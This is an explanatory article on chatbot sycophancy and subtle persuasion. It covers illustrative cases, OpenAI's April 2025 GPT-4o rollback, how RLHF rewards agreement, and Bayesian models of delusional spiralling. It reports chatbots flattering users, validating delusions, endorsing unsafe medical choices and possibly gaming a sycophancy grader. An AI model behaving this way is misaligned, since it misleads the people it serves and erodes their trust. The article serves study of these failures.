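# Diffuse epistemic harms from chatbot sycophancy and subtle persuasion

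## What is a diffuse epistemic harm?

A diffuse epistemic harm makes many people's beliefs less accurate or less independent, usually by a small amount for each person, and those people do not see the change as an injury. "Epistemic" means concerning knowledge and belief. Newspapers and advertising can also cause this kind of harm, but the recent worry is about chatbots, which are programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that hold open-ended conversations using a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. Much of the worry is due to exposure, meaning the number of people or conversations that a harm could affect. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had reached 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and people ask chatbots about medicine, money, law and their private lives.

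Much of the concern is about sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter a user more than the evidence warrants. It drew public attention in April 2025, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withdrew a noticeably sycophantic update of its GPT-4o model. Sycophancy comes partly from training, in which developers adjust a model with a reward signal, a score that makes some responses more likely and others less likely. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that scores derived from human feedback can favour agreement or flattery over accuracy.

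### Three forms of the harm

Nora, an invented user, talks to a chatbot most evenings. Her doctor has put her on tablets for high blood pressure. After a month of normal readings, she tells the chatbot that the condition has evidently gone and that she can stop taking them. The chatbot replies that she knows her own body and that the readings are excellent news, but it doesn't mention that the most likely explanation is that the tablets are working. This is a reinforced false belief, because the reply makes Nora more confident in something she was already wrong about. She would notice only a quick, friendly answer that sounded informed. High blood pressure seldom causes symptoms, so even if hers rises again, she has no reason to think back to the conversation.

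Suppose instead that Nora begins to suspect her colleagues of plotting to force her out. She reports every awkward silence and misdirected email to the chatbot, and it treats each one as further proof. This harm is a validated delusion. It typically develops through delusional spiralling, in which a person grows more confident in an outlandish belief over an extended conversation with a chatbot that supports it. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found cases in which it endorsed elaborate persecution stories and grandiose spiritual identities with words such as "CONFIRMED". Nora would feel that her life at last made sense and that somebody understood her, though her family might notice that something was wrong. Because a delusion can end in a visible crisis, it is the least diffuse of the harms considered here.

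Belief drift is a gradual change in a person's opinions or confidence over repeated use of a chatbot. For example, Nora has no firm view on rent control in January. Throughout the year she asks the chatbot about housing news, and its answers lean slightly in favour of rent control, though each sentence is accurate. By December she supports it. At most she would notice that she now has an opinion, and she would probably credit her own reading for it. Sharma and colleagues argue that such episodes compound, because a person who acts on a distorted belief ends up in circumstances that reflect the distortion, possibly without realising it, and those circumstances then shape how they judge the next question.

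Nora's conversations also have no audience. Human flattery often happens in meetings or at parties, where bystanders can ridicule it. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that chatbot flattery usually happens one to one, without an observer who might correct it.

### The contrast with a failing brake

Faulty car brakes, unlike the harm in Nora's case, cause failures that people can notice and report. In April 2024 the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry after owners of a Cadillac model reported losing brake assistance. By August 2026 the regulator had logged 745 failure reports, 22 crashes or fires and six injuries among 1,164,820 vehicles, according to Potter's *1.16 Million Vehicles Now Under Probe For GM Brake Failure*. That is about one report per 1,560 vehicles, with no deaths. The regulator had not yet called the fault a safety defect,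 but the reports were enough for it to begin an engineering analysis, the last step before a forced recall.

The inquiry could start because a hard brake pedal has an accident signature, meaning a discrete, visible event with a time, a place and a victim that lets people notice and count the harm. Gathering and following up reports of such events is one kind of post-market surveillance, the monitoring of a product for harm after its release. Nora is content with her chatbot, so she has nothing to report.

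Engineers also use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One for the brakes might argue that the car stops within a safe distance because the booster supplies enough force, and cite bench tests as evidence that it does. A defeater is evidence or reasoning that undermines a step in the argument. Hundreds of failures on the road would defeat the step from bench tests to ordinary driving. A chatbot developer might likewise argue that a harmful model would draw complaints. Evidence that users are satisfied when they have been misled would defeat that step, even if it did not show that the model was harmful.

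Some brake faults could not be identified from accidents either. If a new brake booster lengthened the average stopping distance from 40 metres to 41, no driver would feel the difference, but over a million cars a few would hit something they would otherwise have missed. Finding such a fault requires comparing groups. Software developers usually do this with an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get a new version and others keep the old one. To put the result on a common scale, researchers can divide the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results spread around the average. This gives an effect size, written *d*. If stopping distances have a standard deviation of 5 metres, the new booster's effect is *d* = (41 − 40) / 5 = 0.2. Many of the effects researchers have measured for chatbots are about that size.

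### Sycophancy and persuasion

A sycophantic chatbot shifts its stated views towards the user's, whereas a persuasive one shifts the user's views towards its own. The difference matters most when we consider two people instead of one. Suppose Nora supports rent control and her brother opposes it. A sycophantic chatbot gives her the case for it and him the case against, so each becomes better able to argue for the view they already held. A persuasive chatbot with its own leaning moves both of them towards the same position.

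*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models the second process mathematically. Its subject is writing style, so it suggests how opinions could converge but gives no evidence that they do. Each writer has a preferred style *r* and uses a shared language model with a fixed style *q*. Over repeated use, the writer's style settles at (1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull to conform. The difference between two writers shrinks to (1 − λ) times its original size, whatever the value of *q*. For example, if Nora's support for rent control is 5 on a ten-point scale, her brother's is 1, the chatbot's is 7 and λ is one half, the siblings end at 6 and 4, which halves the gap between them. Personalised models, which adapt to each writer's own output, can preserve the differences.

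In the best broad test so far of whether sycophancy hardens disagreement, talking to a chatbot reduced disagreement on balance. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 participants decisions drawn from 30 tasks, recorded which way each person was leaning, and then let some of them consult a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if that argument favoured the person's leaning. Yet the chat brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made answers more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer. A version instructed to be more sycophantic lost much of this benefit, though it did not drive people further apart than having no chat. Sycophancy does seem to push people apart, as critics fear, but at the chatbot's ordinary level of sycophancy, the useful information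 it gave outweighed that effect.

Both processes can also occur in a single conversation. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain to rate whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most of them then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for up to twelve minutes, while a control group recorded their views. Opinions moved towards whichever stance the researchers had assigned to the model, more strongly when that stance was pro-feminist. They also moved in the pro-feminist direction when the model had no assigned stance. Sycophancy appeared in nearly every conversation and affected how people experienced it, but was not associated with opinion change. This is limited evidence that sycophancy is harmless, because there were few conversations without it for comparison. The study does show that a chatbot can be agreeable while moving people's opinions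 in a consistent direction.

Hardening and convergence can also appear in the same data. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants switched to the AI's opposing stance in 21.0% of responses, and in 28.7% held an initial belief more strongly after the AI confirmed it. Some of that confirmation may have been deserved, so the definition of sycophancy has to distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement.

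### Telling sycophancy from its neighbours

Researchers have measured sycophancy in different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with factual errors, endorsing a user's conduct in a quarrel, supporting existing political views and failing to question how a user frames a problem. A chatbot can also flatter a user without agreeing with them, for example by contradicting their confession that they did something wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) calls this social sycophancy.

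*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that covers most of these cases. A response is sycophantic only if the user gives a cue (a belief, preference or self-image), the response shifts towards that cue, and the shift reduces the response's epistemic integrity. A response has epistemic integrity when it is grounded in truth and evidence and makes corrections where they are due. Integrity suffers if the response loses factual support, leaves a doubtful premise unexamined, overstates certainty, abandons independent reasoning, drops a needed correction or omits relevant alternatives. The rule sorts replies about Nora's tablets as follows.

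| What the chatbot does | User cue | Shift towards it | Integrity lost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that the tablets seem to be working | Yes | Yes | No | Warranted agreement |
| Sympathises with her dislike of tablets, but tells her to see her doctor before stopping | Yes | Yes | No | Warmth |
| Gives a wrong figure when she asks what a normal reading is | No | No | Does not arise | Factual error |
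| Agrees that she is cured and can stop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sycophancy |

A chatbot is being sycophantic if it changes its answer because Nora asks "are you sure?", but not if it does so because she produces new evidence. A response can also be sycophantic because of what it leaves out, even if it contains no false statements.

Li and colleagues then grade sycophantic responses by how badly they breach epistemic integrity and by what is at stake. Low severity covers mild distortion, such as soft framing. Medium severity covers responses that accommodate or amplify a questionable belief in a way that may mislead. High severity covers clear reinforcement of a false belief, particularly where serious harm may follow in a high-risk field, as with the advice to stop the tablets. In one example where the two criteria differ, a student challenges the chatbot's suggestion and the chatbot gives in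 with praise, without reassessing anything. They rate the breach of integrity as high but the stakes as low, and settle on medium severity.

The scheme has had little testing so far. Three annotators, two of whom wrote the paper, applied the three-part rule to 48 synthetic exchanges. Their agreement on the final verdict was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, but only 0.46 on whether there was a user cue at all. Nobody has yet tested the severity grades for reliability. The severity scale is also hard to apply to diffuse harms because it grades one response at a time, while drift may consist of hundreds of responses that would each rate as low. If the drift comes from persuasion, the responses may not be sycophantic at all, because the chatbot never moved towards the user.

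### When a changed belief counts as a harm

Changing someone's beliefs is not in itself a harm, because advice has to be able to change minds to be useful. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about behaviour and skills, with the example that people who use GPS can no longer navigate by the stars but have lost nothing that matters to them. A change in belief is a harm if the new belief is less accurate than the old one, if the person holds it with more confidence than the evidence warrants, or if they reached it in a way that they would reject.

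Accuracy and confidence are fairly firm criteria when a belief can be checked against facts. They are separate because a belief can be true but held too confidently. If the evidence makes something 60% likely, a user who leaves the chat 95% sure underestimates the risk of being wrong. The advice about the tablets and the talk of a plot fail both criteria. The criteria are less useful for judging Nora's new position on rent control, which rests partly on values and can't be settled by facts alone. Whether belief drift counts as harm therefore often depends on how the person came to change their mind.

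Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, distinguish belief revision, which is caused by new evidence, from drift, which is caused by repeated nudging from a biased model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports a similar distinction between rational persuasion, which uses honest argument so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs, and manipulation, which works without their full awareness. It adds that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice.

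Philosophers have not settled the matter either. One influential account defines manipulation as hidden influence, which fits Nora's year of housing news fairly well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative but not hidden. Another approach is based on what the person would endorse after full reflection. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) treats this as an attractive aim for AI systems but warns that predicting someone's reflective preferences poorly could itself undermine their autonomy.

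Asking the person has a deeper problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the objection that manipulation can taint reflective judgments as easily as ordinary ones, so that each endorsement needs a further endorsement behind it, without end. If an investigator asks Nora in December whether she minds how she came to support rent control, a year of conversations has already influenced her. If the investigator had asked in January, before the conversations, she might have refused to be moved by anything, including good evidence. Some philosophers reply that reflection counts only if it is free of distorting influences and has the right kind of history. If they are right, an investigator would need to know what the chatbot told Nora over the year and what it left out, as well as what she now believes.

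## How did OpenAI miss and then notice the sycophantic GPT-4o update?

OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because some of its pre-launch tests did not measure sycophancy and, on another, sycophancy improved the model's results. The company withdrew the update within days, after users posted examples of the flattery online. The problem began with how companies train chatbots on human approval.

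### How training on approval rewards agreement

Once a language model has learned to produce text, developers train it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses and a reward signal scores them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores derive from people's judgements. Raters pick the better of two responses, and a second model, called a preference model or reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then use those predictions as scores to train the chatbot, since no company could ask people about every response.

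If raters lean slightly towards agreement, training can turn that into a strong tendency to agree. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In their idealised account, the trained chatbot gives a response *y* with a probability proportional to *p*(*y*) × exp(*β* × *r*(*y*)), where *p*(*y*) is the response's probability before this stage of training, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and *β* measures how hard the developers push for reward. Sycophancy rises exactly when the average of exp(*β* × *r*(*y*)), weighted by *p*(*y*), is higher for responses that endorse the user's false belief than for responses that correct it.

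For example, suppose that before this stage the chatbot agrees 30% of the time that Nora can stop her tablets, and that raters choose the agreeing reply over the correcting one 60% of the time. Suppose also that all agreeing replies earn the same reward, and all correcting replies earn the same slightly lower one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual statistical model of such comparisons, each unit of *β* multiplies the odds of agreement by 60/40, or 1.5. At *β* = 1 the chatbot agrees 39% of the time, and at *β* = 4 it agrees 68% of the time, although the raters' preference is still only 60 to 40. A model that is already confident of the facts is partly protected. If the chatbot had agreed just 1% of the time to begin with, *β* = 4 would have raised that to about 5%.

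Real rewards vary from one reply to the next, which can make sycophancy worse. When *β* is large, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can outweigh corrections that score better on average. In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this bias predicted how a model's behaviour would change.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that raters do lean this way. The researchers tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now long superseded, and found sycophancy in every one. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers then had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's human preference data for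 23 features, and fitted a regression to find which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though the effect was modest. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, giving it replies to 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a demanding test because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against the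 preference model, but using it to pick the highest-scoring of several ordinary responses reduced others. The 2023 results show that training for approval can reward agreement, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must also have contributed.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a later study by researchers at Meta, narrows the claim further by separating justified agreement with users from unjustified agreement. It measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two responses than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of this difference came from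 cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are probably the most similar of the three groups to people who rate replies in ChatGPT, so the 23.4-point difference, the most worrying of these figures, is also the most relevant to the April 2025 update.

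### What changed in the April update

According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of OpenAI's two post-mortems, the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. Each update combined many small adjustments that engineers had tested separately. The April update changed memory, the freshness of the training data and the use of user feedback, and it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

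Adding a new signal can reverse what training rewards even if the older signals stay the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply one point below a frank one, while the thumbs ratings score it three points above. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank reply scores higher by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. If they count for 30%, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights, but a threshold like this would explain how changes that looked beneficial individually could go wrong in combination.

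OpenAI's explanation for the sycophancy is plausible, but the company has not demonstrated it. Its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, similarly reports that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But OpenAI called its own account an early assessment, and neither of its post-mortems describes retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to see whether the flattery went away.

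It is also unclear how new the signal was. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote a commentary with the same title as the second post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. He was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be training on thumbs ratings for the first time after collecting them for a couple of years. But the first post-mortem describes such ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models. Perhaps only the signal's form or weight was new.

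The role of memory, which lets ChatGPT use details from a person's earlier conversations, is even less certain. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested whether personal context increases sycophancy in 14 models. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also increased it, even when that person was not the user, while a long impersonal text reduced it slightly. The experiment used synthetic users, so it makes OpenAI's suspicion more credible but doesn't settle how much memory mattered in April.

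### The checks before launch

OpenAI's review began with offline evaluations, which are automated tests on fixed sets of prompts. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as models that mirror their users, but had not made that research part of the release process. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

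OpenAI then ran what it calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk with a model and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful. OpenAI acknowledges that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but says they were more concerned about its tone and style, and that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Times investigation describes a clearer warning. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that the update, known internally as HH, felt off, did too much to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. But if the Times is right, OpenAI's staff had identified the problem before launch.

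The safety evaluations could block a release. Most of them tested whether a malicious user could get the model to do direct harm, and others covered high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested whether its most capable models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The versions of the update that reached the final round had scored well on safety. But a user who wants praise for a bad business plan is not malicious, and a flattering reply need not break a content rule. OpenAI also measured hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but mostly to track progress over time, not to block a launch.

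Finally, OpenAI ran A/B tests with a small share of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and usage patterns. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that HH stood out among several candidate versions. Four employees told them that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily.

There is no reason to doubt those results, as people in the test probably did like HH. But the test measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. Training had pushed the model towards replies that earn a thumbs-up, and the A/B test then counted thumbs-ups, so a model that had learned to flatter users would pass because of its flattery. A larger sample would not have helped, since it would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

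OpenAI therefore had to choose between good results from automated evaluations and A/B tests and the unease of a few experts. It launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting those results overrule the experts' "vibe checks". An expert's sense that a model is off is usually weak evidence, and a company that always deferred to it would hold back some good updates. But the vibe check was the only one of the four checks that could have revealed this fault, so good results on the others were little reason to dismiss it.

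### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. The company expected users to find the change subtle, and its release notes contained little detail.

Users began complaining almost at once. VentureBeat (2025) describes a Reddit post in which ChatGPT called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, reproduces more of the reply, which also praised the user's thinking on production, safety and marketing. When another user asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. In more serious examples, the model praised the clarity and self-trust of a person pretending to have paranoid delusions, and another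 user posted what they described as an open endorsement of ideas related to terrorism.

OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Willison believed that OpenAI had deleted an instruction to match the user's "vibe", but the company did not confirm this. A prompt can be changed quickly but influences a model's behaviour less than training does, so on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users had the older model back by Tuesday 29 April and that Altman expected paying users to follow later that day. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

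OpenAI attributes its decision to early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, without ranking them. The Times investigation mostly credits the company's most vocal users. In both accounts, OpenAI acted without waiting for a count of injuries. Several of the best-known examples were jokes or deliberate tests and harmed nobody. The people who posted them could see that the praise was unearned because the plans were absurd, and many could compare the model with the one they had used a week earlier. Their screenshots also let other people see the flattery.

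OpenAI had received other warnings earlier, with less effect. In March, Altman and other executives got a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The senders were delighted with ChatGPT, so their emails did not read like reports of a fault. OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence campaigns, so the company was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

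Also in March, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published research on how ChatGPT affected its users' emotional wellbeing. It included a month-long study of 981 people and survey responses from more than 4,000. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this does not show whether heavy use caused the problems or troubled people used it more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the company did not adopt the idea until months later, after learning how severely some users had suffered.

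### Why a milder change might have passed

The complaints worked quickly because the flattery was blatant and appeared suddenly. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that people were discussing sycophancy only because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". Stewart expected later systems to flatter more skilfully and be harder to catch.

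The rollback provides some evidence for this view. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, and told the public that it was more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GG as sycophantic too, and Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding. GG had been the default model for about a month before HH appeared, and no outcry had forced the company to withdraw it. After the rollback, it became the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

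Users seem to have reacted to the jump from GG to HH rather than to the level of sycophancy itself. OpenAI published no sycophancy scores for the two versions, so we can't say how far apart they were. If the company had reached HH's level through five small updates, users would have had much less contrast to notice with each one.

User feedback helped cause the fault and also revealed it. A user who gives a thumbs-up is judging one reply, usually immediately and without seeing an alternative. If the reply is flattering, the rater is the person being flattered. Users who complained on Reddit and X described a pattern across many replies, often compared it with ChatGPT's earlier behaviour, and explained what was wrong. OpenAI had averaged the ratings into a single score, so many mildly pleased users could outweigh a smaller number who found the model absurd.

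The users who complain loudest are not a representative sample. After the rollback, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of Model Behavior, said some people had appreciated the model's outgoing personality, according to VentureBeat. Complaints could alert OpenAI to a problem but could not show how many conversations it had affected or whether anyone's beliefs had changed.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

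The two post-mortems contain about a dozen commitments, and OpenAI's clearest success has been in testing for sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, reports that OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The April A/B test had no measure of sycophancy and relied on whether people were pleased.

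These results call for some caution because GPT-5 was trained against a sycophancy score. A model can learn to score well with a particular grader while remaining sycophantic in ways the grader does not detect, and OpenAI did not explain how much the scoring in training differed from the scoring in the tests.

More recent reports are less informative about sycophancy. In October 2025 OpenAI added a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), which cover later default models, include simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but neither has a section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still measure it internally, but outsiders cannot use these reports to check whether the improvement in GPT-5 has lasted.

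OpenAI also promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, gives some sign of a more formal process. It describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company uses it internally. But OpenAI presents this evaluation as part of securing its own development work, so it is unclear whether a model with an overly flattering personality would fail it.

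A decision in August 2026 gives a better idea of how OpenAI weighs conflicting results. In offline tests that simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of messages from GPT-5.6 Sol, a new model for ChatGPT, complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for its predecessor, a statistically significant difference. OpenAI released the model despite this decline because tests with real users had not shown an increase in undesirable responses. It had more reason to trust its user tests than in April 2025, because these measured the harm itself.

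Evidence on the other main promises comes from the Times investigation, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) and a post on OpenAI's alignment blog.

| Promise | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Measure how well models follow the Model Spec | Carried out. OpenAI reports compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant |
| Announce even subtle updates | Carried out at least once. OpenAI announced a small change to GPT-5.5 Instant's style on 28 May 2026 |
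| Explain the known limitations of each update | Doubtful. The May 2026 announcement does not discuss the new style's weaknesses |
| Let users choose between personalities | Carried out by November 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| Let volunteers try some updates before launch | Unclear. OpenAI planned this only for some cases |
| Give expert spot checks more weight | Hard for outsiders to verify |

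OpenAI also revised the Model Spec in August 2026 to clarify how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. Handling such premises is a major part of the sycophancy problem, but a written rule did not prevent the April update.

In the first post-mortem, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It has not published a measure of this, and it still has a commercial incentive to encourage frequent use. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Users' daily return to ChatGPT was also one of the measures on which HH had done best.

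## How can agreement alone make a reasonable person more wrong?

Users noticed that the April 2025 update was sycophantic because its praise was absurd. But a chatbot can mislead even someone who ignores praise, because when it agrees with her, it selects evidence that supports her view. If she treats that evidence as a fair sample, careful reasoning will make her more confident whether or not she is right.

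### Counting one-sided evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a rational person should change a belief when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the belief is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true, divided by its probability if the belief is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change a person's confidence in the belief.

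Suppose Nora thinks it 60% likely that a herbal supplement lowers blood pressure, which gives odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. She asks a chatbot, which describes five real studies that found a benefit. She assumes that a study will find a benefit two-thirds of the time if the supplement works and one-third of the time, by chance, if it doesn't. Each study therefore doubles her odds. After five studies, her odds are 1.5 × 2⁵ = 48, a probability of 48/49, or about 98%.

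Her arithmetic is correct, but the chatbot picked only studies that supported her. In a large literature it could have found five such studies whether or not the supplement worked, so the real likelihood ratio was 1 and she should have stayed at 60%. The chatbot told her nothing false, but she was mistaken about how it had chosen the studies.

Now suppose Nora knows that the chatbot deliberately picks a supporting study half the time and picks at random otherwise. If the supplement works, she will hear a supporting study with probability ½ + ½ × ⅔ = 5/6. If it doesn't, the probability is ½ + ½ × ⅓ = 2/3. Each supporting study therefore multiplies her odds by 5/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1.25, so five of them raise her odds to 1.5 × 1.25⁵, or about 4.6, and her confidence to about 82%. An unfavourable study still halves her odds, because the chatbot mentions one only when it is picking at random.

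The difference matters more as the conversation goes on. If the supplement doesn't work, this chatbot will mention about two supporting studies for every unfavourable one. After ten supporting and five unfavourable studies, a user who took them all at face value would again be 98% sure it works. Nora, who allows for the selection, would have fallen to about 30%. She needs to know how often the chatbot chooses studies to please her, but not which ones. If it does this more often than she thinks, her correction will be too small.

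Industry exploited this weakness long before chatbots existed. In 1954 a research committee set up by American tobacco companies sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research on smoking. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this strategy. Its simulated scientists compare an old treatment, which works half the time, with a new one that is slightly better. Simulated policymakers apply Bayes' rule to reports from the scientists and from a propagandist, who shares only genuine results that happen to favour the old treatment. Under many settings, the scientists converged on the truth while the policymakers became almost certain that the old treatment was better. The strategy works on questions where honest studies sometimes point the wrong way, because the propagandist then always has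 genuine results to share.

A sycophantic chatbot, unlike a propagandist, has no conclusion of its own to promote, so it is less obvious that talking to one would shift a person's beliefs in any particular direction.

### A simulated conversation

In February 2026 Kartik Chandra and three colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a model of such a conversation. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, describes it in detail. A user is unsure about one fact, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are safe, but she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of that. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

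1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random in line with her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately receives two pieces of evidence. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one item. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it gives whatever report would most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, and invents one if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two items at random and reports it accurately.
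4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot always picks at random and always reports accurately.

Each report multiplies or divides her odds by 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5. The researchers counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" delusional spiral if she became 99% sure of the falsehood at any point in 100 rounds. If she starts at even odds, reaching that level takes 12 more reports against vaccines than for them.

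The first and third steps form a feedback loop. A user who happens to hear a few misleading reports early on is more likely to voice the false belief. The bot then supports it, which makes her more likely to voice it again.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 sycophancy rates. With an impartial bot, spirals were very rare and came from runs of bad luck. They were significantly more common at a sycophancy rate of 10%, although the model's settings imply that no more than about 3% of users spiralled, compared with under 1% with the impartial bot. At 100%, half of the users spiralled, because they started at 50% and a bot that always agrees gives them no information about the world. Where each user ended up depended largely on the opinion she happened to voice first.

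The researchers also tested a bot that made random claims at the same rate, without regard to the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but significantly fewer at every rate above zero. In the model, agreement therefore causes harm beyond that caused by false statements.

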